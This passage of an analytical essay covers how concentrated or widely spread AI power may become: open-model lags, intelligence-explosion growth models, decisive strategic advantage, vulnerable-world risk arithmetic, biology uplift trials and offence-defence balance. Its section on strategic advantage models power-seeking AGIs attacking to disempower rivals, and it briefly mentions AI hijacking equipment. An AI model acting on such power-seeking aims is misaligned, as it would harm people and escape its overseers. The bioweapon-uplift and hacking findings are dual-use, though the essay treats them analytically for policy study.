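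These factors depend on the choice of scale. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially on the underlying scale, which tracks the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A player can be a sixteenth as strong on the underlying scale and a few hundred points behind in Elo, and it is not clear that either scale is right.

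Power depends not only on capability but also on chips to run the AI on, factories, money, armies, allies and legal authority. A country whose AI is a sixteenth as capable may still have nuclear weapons, and a company with a slightly weaker model and ten times as many chips may get more done than its rival. But a small edge in capability could matter a great deal if it lets one side find a flaw in the other's networks first.

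### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best model of any kind by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed companies do not always release their best models.

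Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got as far on that network as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

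The gap may not keep narrowing. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result did not show whether open models would repeat those jumps. The Decoder later reported that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open model, beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put GLM-5.3's lag in hacking at six to seven months. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the gap has widened again. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap at four to eight months, narrower than it had been two years before. On all of these measures, open models have recently been less than a year behind.

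The leading companies' models are closer to one another in capability than open models are to them. In the table Epoch AI published in May, the best models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of each other, with overlapping margins of error. So if every developer stopped publishing weights, several companies would still have leading models of similar capability. Developers of open models already keep some of their models closed. Alibaba, for example, published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in 2025 but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only through its own servers.

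### Copying, falling costs and shared training

Companies that keep their weights private can still lose their lead through *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anyone with access to the stronger company's product can try this, without having to rediscover what that company worked out. But the new model learns only from the answers it is trained on. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. One possible reason is that American companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves fewer such answers to copy.

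A rival that steals the leader's weights matches the leader's capability at once if it has enough chips to run the model, but it doesn't get the team that is building the next one. If capability doubles every month and the thief makes no progress of its own, the leader will be 16 times as capable as the thief after four months. The theft would matter for longer if the stolen model could do AI research, because the thief could then use it to start improving the model.

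Followers benefit more steadily from the fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which scored about 126 on the index in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ computing operations to train. In 2025 OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 141 with less than a quarter as many operations. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 from six months earlier with about a hundredth of the computing, although the estimate of Grok 4's computing is speculative. According to Epoch AI, models that run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

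Using open models can also be much cheaper. A long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. It cost just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. But leaders also benefit from cheaper training, because they can apply the same savings to many more chips. Falling costs therefore make last year's capability widely available but don't necessarily help others catch up with the leaders.

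Decentralised training might let people without a large data centre pool their chips. Ordinary training uses thousands of chips placed close together because they have to exchange results constantly. In decentralised training, each site works alone for a while and then sends a compressed summary of its results to the others over the internet. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way, on machines across three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, or fragments of words. By a standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

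Covenant-72B, a later project that let volunteers join and leave freely, reported in 2026 that it had trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The same rule gives about 5 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the estimate for Kimi K2.5 and less than a hundredth of the one for GPT-5. Decentralised training therefore works, but far below the scale of frontier models, and the main obstacle may be finding enough people willing to lend enough chips. It could make AI harder for governments to control long before it produces leading models, because there is no single data centre to inspect or shut down.

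### When AI speeds up AI research

All these ways of catching up take time, and automated research could make that time more costly. Economists often describe research progress with the equation

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is 1 or less, because researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is greater than zero because new ideas get harder to find. Some recent models take A to be how efficiently AI uses its chips. If AI does all the research, the labour available is then the stock of chips, C, multiplied by A, and the equation becomes

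Ȧ = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it down, and growth becomes faster than exponential. The equation also shows why chips concentrate progress. If λ is one half, a developer with the leader's software but a tenth of the chips advances at about a third of the leader's pace.

In models of this kind, growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody expects that literally, but Ord argues that even approaching it is harder than the models suggest, because they treat progress as continuous. Someone has to design, train and test a system before it can help build the next one, and Ord calls the length of each round the *generation time*. If the generation time stays at three months, capability is finite at every date, no matter how much each round adds. If the first round takes two years and each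 later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years, and capability reaches infinity even if each round adds the same fixed amount.

Ord doubts that rounds of improvement can get arbitrarily short. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, but improving its training takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off near a ceiling.

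The capability gap between a leader and a rival four months behind would widen and then close. Suppose that capability doubles every four months at first and every month in the fast phase. The leader's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16, then disappears when the rival reaches the ceiling four months after the leader. A leader who wants a permanent advantage therefore has to use the lead while it lasts. Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stall early because of the limits of the AI it started from. Two developers with different designs might then level off at different levels of capability, and the rival might never catch up.

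Even a finite acceleration could threaten the balance. If automated research made progress only ten times faster, a rival four months behind would be missing what used to be 40 months of progress. It would also be hard to predict how far an acceleration will go. Ord shows that monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent fits a curve that never reaches infinity, and he suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

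Who benefits depends partly on which kind of research AI speeds up. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three ways AI could accelerate its own progress: by improving AI software, improving chip technology and increasing chip production. An explosion might run on software alone, on software and chip technology, or on all three. A software-only explosion most threatens distribution, because one company could achieve it quickly and perhaps secretly with chips it already has. The other two would require equipment makers, chip factories and power stations, spread across many firms in several countries. Those firms would have more time to notice and could demand a share of the benefits, though a country with most of the world's factories might still come to dominate.

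### From a lead to control

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Getting one requires a way to disable rivals or make them submit, and enough time to use it before they catch up or protect themselves.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who wrote the polarity problem draft, model the timing. They imagine that the first AGI to finish developing, or "take off", starts preparing an attack and the second starts preparing a defence when its own turn comes. The leader wins if

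attack time < lag + defence time

If a rival is about 60 days behind the leader and needs three days to defend itself, an attack that takes six days will almost certainly succeed. If the rival is only about 15 days behind and the attack takes about 30 days, the rival is usually safe by day 18, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the leader's chance of success at roughly 0.3 per cent. By this test, a rival four months behind would be protected only if an attack took more than four months to prepare. However, the relevant lag is that of the nearest rival, which may be much shorter than the lag of open models.

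Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the time an AGI takes to develop does not affect the outcome, because they assume it is the same for every AGI and so cancels out of the condition. Ord's point that faster progress favours the leader could still hold, because faster progress could also shorten the attack time. A leader with 16 times its rival's capability would probably need less time to plan an attack than one with only twice its rival's capability, even if the rival were four months behind in both cases.

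More rivals make a single winner less likely, because the leader has to defeat all of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had a 90 per cent chance against each of five rivals, independently of the others, its chance against all five would be 59 per cent. An AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has good reason to defend itself first. A leader that could win may still hold back if a failed attack would end valuable trade or bring retaliation. If the leader would lose nothing by failing, the model predicts that it will attack whenever it has any chance of success.

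The biggest uncertainty is whether a suitable attack exists. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as an action that permanently disempowers an undefended rival, and assume the AGIs seek power. It's not obvious how a lead in AI would let one state neutralise another's nuclear submarines within a few months, and a rival that expected to lose them might go to war first. A leader might also gain control without an attack, by winning over its rivals' customers, hiring their staff and buying up their suppliers. This could take years, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model leaves it out.

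### Whether the order of arrival settles the outcome

*Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (Williams, 2025), a speculative preprint by an independent researcher, makes the more sweeping claim that whichever kind of AI comes first will permanently decide the outcome. Williams contrasts AGI with "decentralized collective intelligence", in which many parties reason and solve problems as a network. If AGI comes first, he expects hierarchy, monopoly and competition for power. If the network reaches critical mass first, he expects stable cooperation. He argues that either result would reinforce itself until switching became practically impossible, by analogy with technologies that won because they were early and wealth that grows because it is already large. He says the ideas came from an internal visualisation of intelligence and that others can check them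 against established science.

Ord's simplest growth equation, Ȧ = kA^r, offers one way to test the logic. Suppose two developers follow it with the same k and r, one starts ahead, and neither copies the other. If r is less than 1, the ratio between their capabilities shrinks towards 1 and the early lead fades. If r is exactly 1, the ratio stays the same, and if r is greater than 1, it grows without limit. An early lead therefore lasts only if r is at least 1, and even then copying or a shared ceiling can undo it. Coming first may matter a great deal, but Williams needs more than analogies to show that these conditions hold.

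The idea is also hard to test against history, because it is unclear what counts as the network arriving. Science and markets already join many minds in solving problems. If they count, decentralised intelligence existed centuries before AI, yet it did not prevent a few companies from dominating the field. Otherwise, we need a way to recognise the network when it appears. So far closed companies have led, with open developers some months behind. This is neither monopoly nor stable cooperation, though Williams could reply that AGI hasn't arrived yet. He proposes testing the idea with simulations, historical case studies and analyses of intelligence networks. The most useful cases would be technologies that began under central control and later spread, as computing did from mainframes to personal computers, because his theory implies that such a reversal should be nearly impossible for AI.

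## How risk grows with the number of people who could cause a catastrophe

If powerful AI stays in many hands, simple arithmetic suggests that the world will eventually break down. Suppose N parties each have the means to cause a global catastrophe, and each has the same small chance p of doing so in any given year, whatever the others do. The chance that one party causes no catastrophe in a year is 1 − p. The chance that none of them causes one in T years is

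(1 − p)^(NT) ≈ e^(−pNT)

The approximation is very close when p is small. The table shows the results if p is one in a million.

| Parties with the means | No catastrophe in a year | No catastrophe in a century | Median wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 690 years |
| 10,000 | 99% | 37% | 69 years |
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.005% | 7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | practically nil | 8 months |

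Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each year would seem safe to everyone who knew them. A thousand such people would probably go a century without causing one, but a million would probably cause one within a year. The risk depends only on the product of N and p, so giving a technology to ten times as many people is as dangerous as making each holder ten times more likely to misuse it.

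### Surviving indefinitely

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Here it is about pN a year. No constant hazard rate above zero is low enough to survive forever. At one in ten thousand a year, the chance of survival is 37 per cent after ten thousand years and keeps shrinking towards zero. If the hazard rate h(t) changes over time, the chance of surviving to year T is

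exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. The chance of surviving indefinitely is therefore above zero only if the total over all future time is finite, and a hazard that keeps falling may still fall too slowly for that. If the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every 20 years, the total is about 0.29 and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 75 per cent. If the hazard after t years is instead 0.01/(1 + t/100), it halves in the first century and is down to a tenth of its starting value after 900 years, but the total grows without limit. The chance of survival is then 50 per cent after a century and 10 per cent after 900 years, and it continues to fall towards zero.

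As the number of holders (N) grows, the hazard falls only if each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe (p) shrinks faster. If N doubles every ten years and p halves every ten years, the hazard stays the same.

### Sotos's estimate

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this arithmetic to ask why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations. His model has the same two parameters and assumes that the first use of a civilisation-ending technology always succeeds, which gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(pN) years. Sotos puts today's N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because he counts only people who can also deliver such a weapon on a large enough scale. He thinks biotechnology could raise that number enormously, since organisms copy themselves and spread without heavy industry.

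To estimate how many people might have the skills, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found nearly 1.6 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more publications. None of these people was known to be able to end civilisation, and Sotos notes that far fewer were engineering organisms, but he worries that one new discovery could quickly give many of them the means. With ten thousand people holding the means and p at one in ten million, the median survival time is about 700 years, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster in the first ten. If the number of holders grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

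Sotos also imagines a million hospital staff who routinely write custom viruses to treat patients. To keep the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent over ten years, p, each person's yearly chance of causing one, would have to be below one in a billion, which he suspects human nature makes impossible. Even at one in a billion, only one in 10²⁴ civilisations with a million such people would survive 56,000 years. Sotos offers this as an explanation for why we have not detected other civilisations.

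That last result assumes the hazard never falls. Sotos defends this assumption by arguing that each new attack may need its own defence. If a million attacks are possible and each takes a year to counter, the danger lasts a million years. But that conclusion would not follow if defenders found protection against whole classes of attack.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back. Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs are far harder to make, and he thinks we were lucky that physics made them so.

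Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law or solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade, or something equally bad. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

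He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability, and reducing the number of holders would not help equally with all of them.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | Would fewer holders help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | Yes, a great deal |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive power | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Little, while at least two rivals remain |
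| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage because it benefits them | Global warming several times worse than the real problem | Only if most people lose access |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Little, because one user is enough |

The arithmetic of N and p describes Type 1, where the number of attackers needed depends on how much damage each can do. Homemade nuclear bombs would devastate civilisation only if hundreds of people each destroyed a city, whereas a sufficiently lethal pathogen might need to be released only once. Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual of people who can't be deterred exceeds one in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide.

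Halving that group would halve the hazard in Sotos's model, but Bostrom thinks it might reduce Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because we don't know how many attackers it would take to cause devastation. Suppose the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning five powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers then changes the outcome only if the required number lies between the old total and the new one, which has about a 6 per cent chance of happening. Sotos's model, by contrast, assumes that one attacker is always enough and estimates how long it will be before one acts.

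### Mistakes by people who mean well

People with good intentions can also cause a catastrophe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups whose members all want the common good and can each act alone on behalf of everyone. If each member follows their own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, because the most optimistic member effectively decides for everyone. Suppose publishing a discovery would be harmful, and each scientist who knows about it has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance of publication is 5 per cent with one scientist, 64 per cent with twenty and over 99 per cent with a hundred. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because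 everyone else valued the item less.

The same thing can happen when several developers have equally dangerous models and each can publish the weights. Once one of them does, the others' caution makes little difference.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that discourages people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that they concede the historical record does not support it. Independent judgement makes it more likely that someone will expose a danger or pursue a good idea that most people wrongly reject. The case for conformity is therefore strongest for irreversible actions that could do enormous harm.

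### How well the assumptions hold

Several steps determine p. Someone has to attempt a catastrophe, or blunder towards one, then get the technical work right and overcome any defences. Suppose one holder in a million tries each year, one attempt in twenty works, and defences contain nine out of ten of those that work. Then p is five in a billion, and with a million holders the median wait is about 140 years, compared with eight months if every attempt caused a catastrophe. But if all eight billion people had the means, the same p would produce an average of 40 catastrophes a year. So it helps a lot that few people try and most attempts fail when thousands or millions of people have the means, but that doesn't make it safe to give the means to everyone.

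Holders don't act independently either. They work in teams, where colleagues may notice something wrong, and they imitate one another. If attempts are independent and average one a year, about 37 per cent of years will have none. That rises to 90 per cent if the attempts come in bursts of ten with the same yearly average. Bunching delays the first disaster, although ten attacks at once may overwhelm defences that could have handled them one by one.

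Independence is especially doubtful for AI agents. Sotos would count machines that had the means to cause a catastrophe, which could make N enormous. But copies of one model share its flaws, so the number of different models may matter more than the number of copies when the harm comes from the model itself. The number of users matters when the harm comes from their instructions.

Nobody knows what p is, and this makes survival more likely than the formula implies for the average value of p. If p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, its average is one in a million. With a million holders, the chance of getting through a year is then 57 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if p is known to be one in a million. Sotos claims the opposite, that a spread of values around the same average makes survival less likely. That is true when the spread comes from differences between holders,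 because one person who is certain to attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, but not when it comes from uncertainty about how dangerous holders are in general.

We can learn little about such small chances from a peaceful history. If the 180,000 experienced authors in Sotos's search had all had the means for ten years, and p were one in a million, there would still be about a 17 per cent chance that none of them would have used it. A peaceful history is also weaker evidence against a much higher p than it seems, because a catastrophe might have left nobody to observe it.

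It's also unclear whether the number of people able to cause a catastrophe is rising. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom's paper of the same name, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. He warns against designing policy around very unlikely extreme cases.

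### Whether AI helps beginners in the laboratory

Biology has the best direct evidence on whether AI increases the number of capable people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using large language models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

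Laboratory work gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. They had an equipped laboratory but no scientific instruction. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

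Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). But the AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. About 69 per cent of its members kept cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a modest hindrance to a considerable benefit.

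Low completion rates made the trial much less informative than planned. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and didn't require participants to join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier AI could do.

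People often got less out of the models than the models could do on their own. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on a 322-question test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Human experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it and novices with AI scored 28 per cent, but the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent on their own. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

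Bad advice was also a problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one of the harder tasks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested and used wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 people succeeded at the task. So up to 41 per cent of those who started correctly may have managed the manual part, although we can't know how the others would have done with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. No comparable trial of those models seems to have been published.

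Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak are more worried about the manual work itself. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial gives them some support, since a few beginners completed the core tasks without AI. But these people had free use of a laboratory and were paid to attend, and completing the tasks falls far short of causing a pandemic.

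In the calculation using N and p, making success 1.4 times as likely would cut a median wait of 700 years to 500. AI could have a much larger effect by leading more people to think an attempt was worth making, but the trial did not measure that.

### What the remedy would risk

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals so effectively that they can't carry out an attack, and governing the world well enough to make states cooperate. He thinks the first two offer only limited protection. Stopping all invention would be a catastrophe in itself, and motives would have to change in almost every dangerous person. Policing and global governance may both be necessary, because an attack could begin in a single state that refused to police its citizens.

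Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. Monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Because a new danger might leave only days or hours to respond, he suggests governments might have to build such a system in advance and leave most of it unused.

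Bostrom admits that even an unused system would make oppression more likely. Surveillance on this scale could protect dictators from rebellion and make people afraid to express unpopular views. A world government could also become a bad singleton, with no better-run neighbours to encourage reform. Harsh policing could increase p by giving more people a reason to want the system destroyed.

The same arithmetic applies to the risk that a world authority turns into a permanent tyranny. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, the authority has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it for a century. A thousand holders, each with a one-in-a-million chance a year of causing a catastrophe, have the same chance of avoiding one. If the two outcomes are equally bad, an authority that prevented every attack would still be no safer than leaving a thousand holders alone, though it would be far safer than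 leaving a million alone. Nobody has measured either rate, so we can't tell which case is closer to our own.

Governments can also reduce the number of people who could cause a catastrophe without watching everyone. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines. These measures would not affect most people's lives or most uses of AI. They work only if dangerous work requires something scarce that governments can control, so they would be useless against a bomb made from common materials such as glass, metal and a battery.

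## Whether defence keeps pace with attack

The risk from a million people with dangerous tools also depends on what share of their attacks society can stop. If defences improve from containing 90 out of 100 attacks that would otherwise work to containing 99, the world can have ten times as many attackers with no increase in risk. AI could improve defences that much, but it could also help attackers get past them.

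The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, measure it by dividing what the defender spends by the least an attacker must spend to expect a given degree of success. If $1 million of attack is enough to overcome $3 million of defence, the ratio is 3, and a higher ratio means that attacking is easier. They show that the balance can shift when both sides increase their spending in proportion, even if their weapons stay the same. Earlier theorists mostly treated it as a fixed property of an era's technology.

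### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

One of their main examples is the search for flaws in software. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of all the flaws, so the number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

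S = A × (N − D) / N

The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides put in the same effort.

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides find only a few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Once the defender has found more than half, most flaws the attacker finds are ones the defender already knows. An attacker who works twice as hard does better until the defender has found all ten flaws, and then has nothing left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat AI tools that search for flaws as extra effort on both sides and expect them, other things being equal, to help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

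They list four conditions that together guarantee this reversal:

- A defender who fully covers a weak point leaves the attacker almost nothing to gain there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every weak point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can find a point that the defender has left open.
- The attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

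Real software may not meet the first two. The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, but developers constantly change their programs. Suppose they add ten flaws each month, and defenders then find and fix half of all the flaws present. The number remaining settles at ten. If AI lets programmers write ten times as much code of the same quality, defenders have to fix 91 per cent of the flaws each month to keep the number at ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this limit, and think defence wins decisively only if defenders find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

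The model also treats a flaw as closed as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the model to "trailing-edge" organisations, makes the reversal depend on the defender both finding and fixing flaws. A hospital that never installs the fix gains nothing from the discovery and may be worse off, because attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw.

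Another of the model's assumptions, that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, is unfavourable to defenders. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, where both find the same flaws in the same order, an attacker who makes no more effort than the defender gets no zero-days. When many parties run copies of a few AI models, the copies share weaknesses, but in the search for flaws their similarity helps the defence.

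Attackers also usually need more than one flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse the Mathematics of AI Security Asymmetry* describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that every step on a path must work but one working path is enough. Suppose a network has 100 independent paths of five steps each, and each step works 30 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one path works is 22 per cent. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 50 per cent, the chance of a breach rises to 96 per cent. If the defender then adds four more barriers to every path, each with the same 50 per cent success rate for the attacker, it falls to 18 per cent. Small improvements in attack can therefore make a breach much more likely, but extra layers of defence can offset them, as long as the same trick doesn't defeat several layers.

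### Building defences first

Buterin's programme, d/acc, would deliberately shift the balance towards defence by speeding up technologies that protect people. He first described it in *My techno-optimism*, a 2023 essay that divides defence into four areas. *Physical defence* includes ways to survive disruption, such as local supplies that keep people alive when trade stops. *Biological defence* includes clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and vaccines that many places can make. *Cyber defence* covers attacks where people can easily agree who the attacker is, and *information defence* covers deception and propaganda, where people often can't easily agree on this.

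The programme also has a political purpose. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin credits mountains with helping Switzerland, a very decentralised country, survive among stronger neighbours. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he argues that a world where attack is easy faces either a constant risk of catastrophe or a protector who takes permanent control. Better defence would make both global instability and a new concentration of power less likely. But mountains can also shelter local strongmen, and Buterin concedes in the first essay that a distant central government may leave people at the mercy of whoever rules nearby.

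The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that there may not be time. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up good technologies won't be enough, and governments must also slow down dangerous ones. His first answer is to make people who use AI to cause harm liable for it, and possibly the companies that offer or develop the AI too. He also suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do catastrophic damage, which would give slow organisations a reason to fix their systems before anyone attacks.

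If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could exempt their own army. If research speed is proportional to the square root of the number of chips, as in the earlier example of a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips, two years with 1 per cent of the chips would bring only about two and a half months of normal progress. But any one of the three bodies could halt the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, which would give each of them a lot of central control in a programme that aims to avoid it.

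Buterin calls both measures stopgaps because he expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. Epoch AI found that models running on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year, which suggests that the delay is shorter than he expected.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to decide which defences to build. It divides the route to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Most AI safety measures work on the first two stages, for example by training models to refuse requests or limiting who gets access. Bernardi and colleagues expect these measures to become less practical as training gets cheaper and more developers can afford it.

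*Adaptation* takes the spread of AI as given and reduces the damage at the last three stages. Suppose terrorists plan to use AI to attack a power grid. Governments can help *avoid* the attack by tracing and prosecuting such groups across borders. Grid operators can *defend* by finding and fixing flaws before the attackers exploit them. If the power still goes out, backup generators at hospitals and rehearsed repairs *remedy* some of the harm. If measures at each stage independently halve the expected damage, together they cut it to an eighth.

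Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeatedly identify the risks, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked. They call a society resilient if it can do this well. The slowest part may be carrying out responses that everyone already knows are needed. They point out that countries took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

### How much protection a few months can buy

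AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for this work an *adaptation buffer*, which begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Governments can keep track of the few organisations able to train the most advanced models because training them always takes enormous computing clusters. But a model that can help a beginner attack a power grid is no less dangerous once better models appear, and it keeps getting cheaper to build.

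Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. If evaluators forecast a capability six months before frontier models have it, and open models take another four months to catch up, the buffer is ten months.

Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how fast organisations install fixes. Suppose a company lets defenders use a new model that finds flaws in common software, and a comparable open model appears four or seven months later. Defenders spend the first month finding flaws and writing fixes, and organisations then install the fixes at a steady rate. That rate differs greatly between organisations, so the table gives three illustrative rates.

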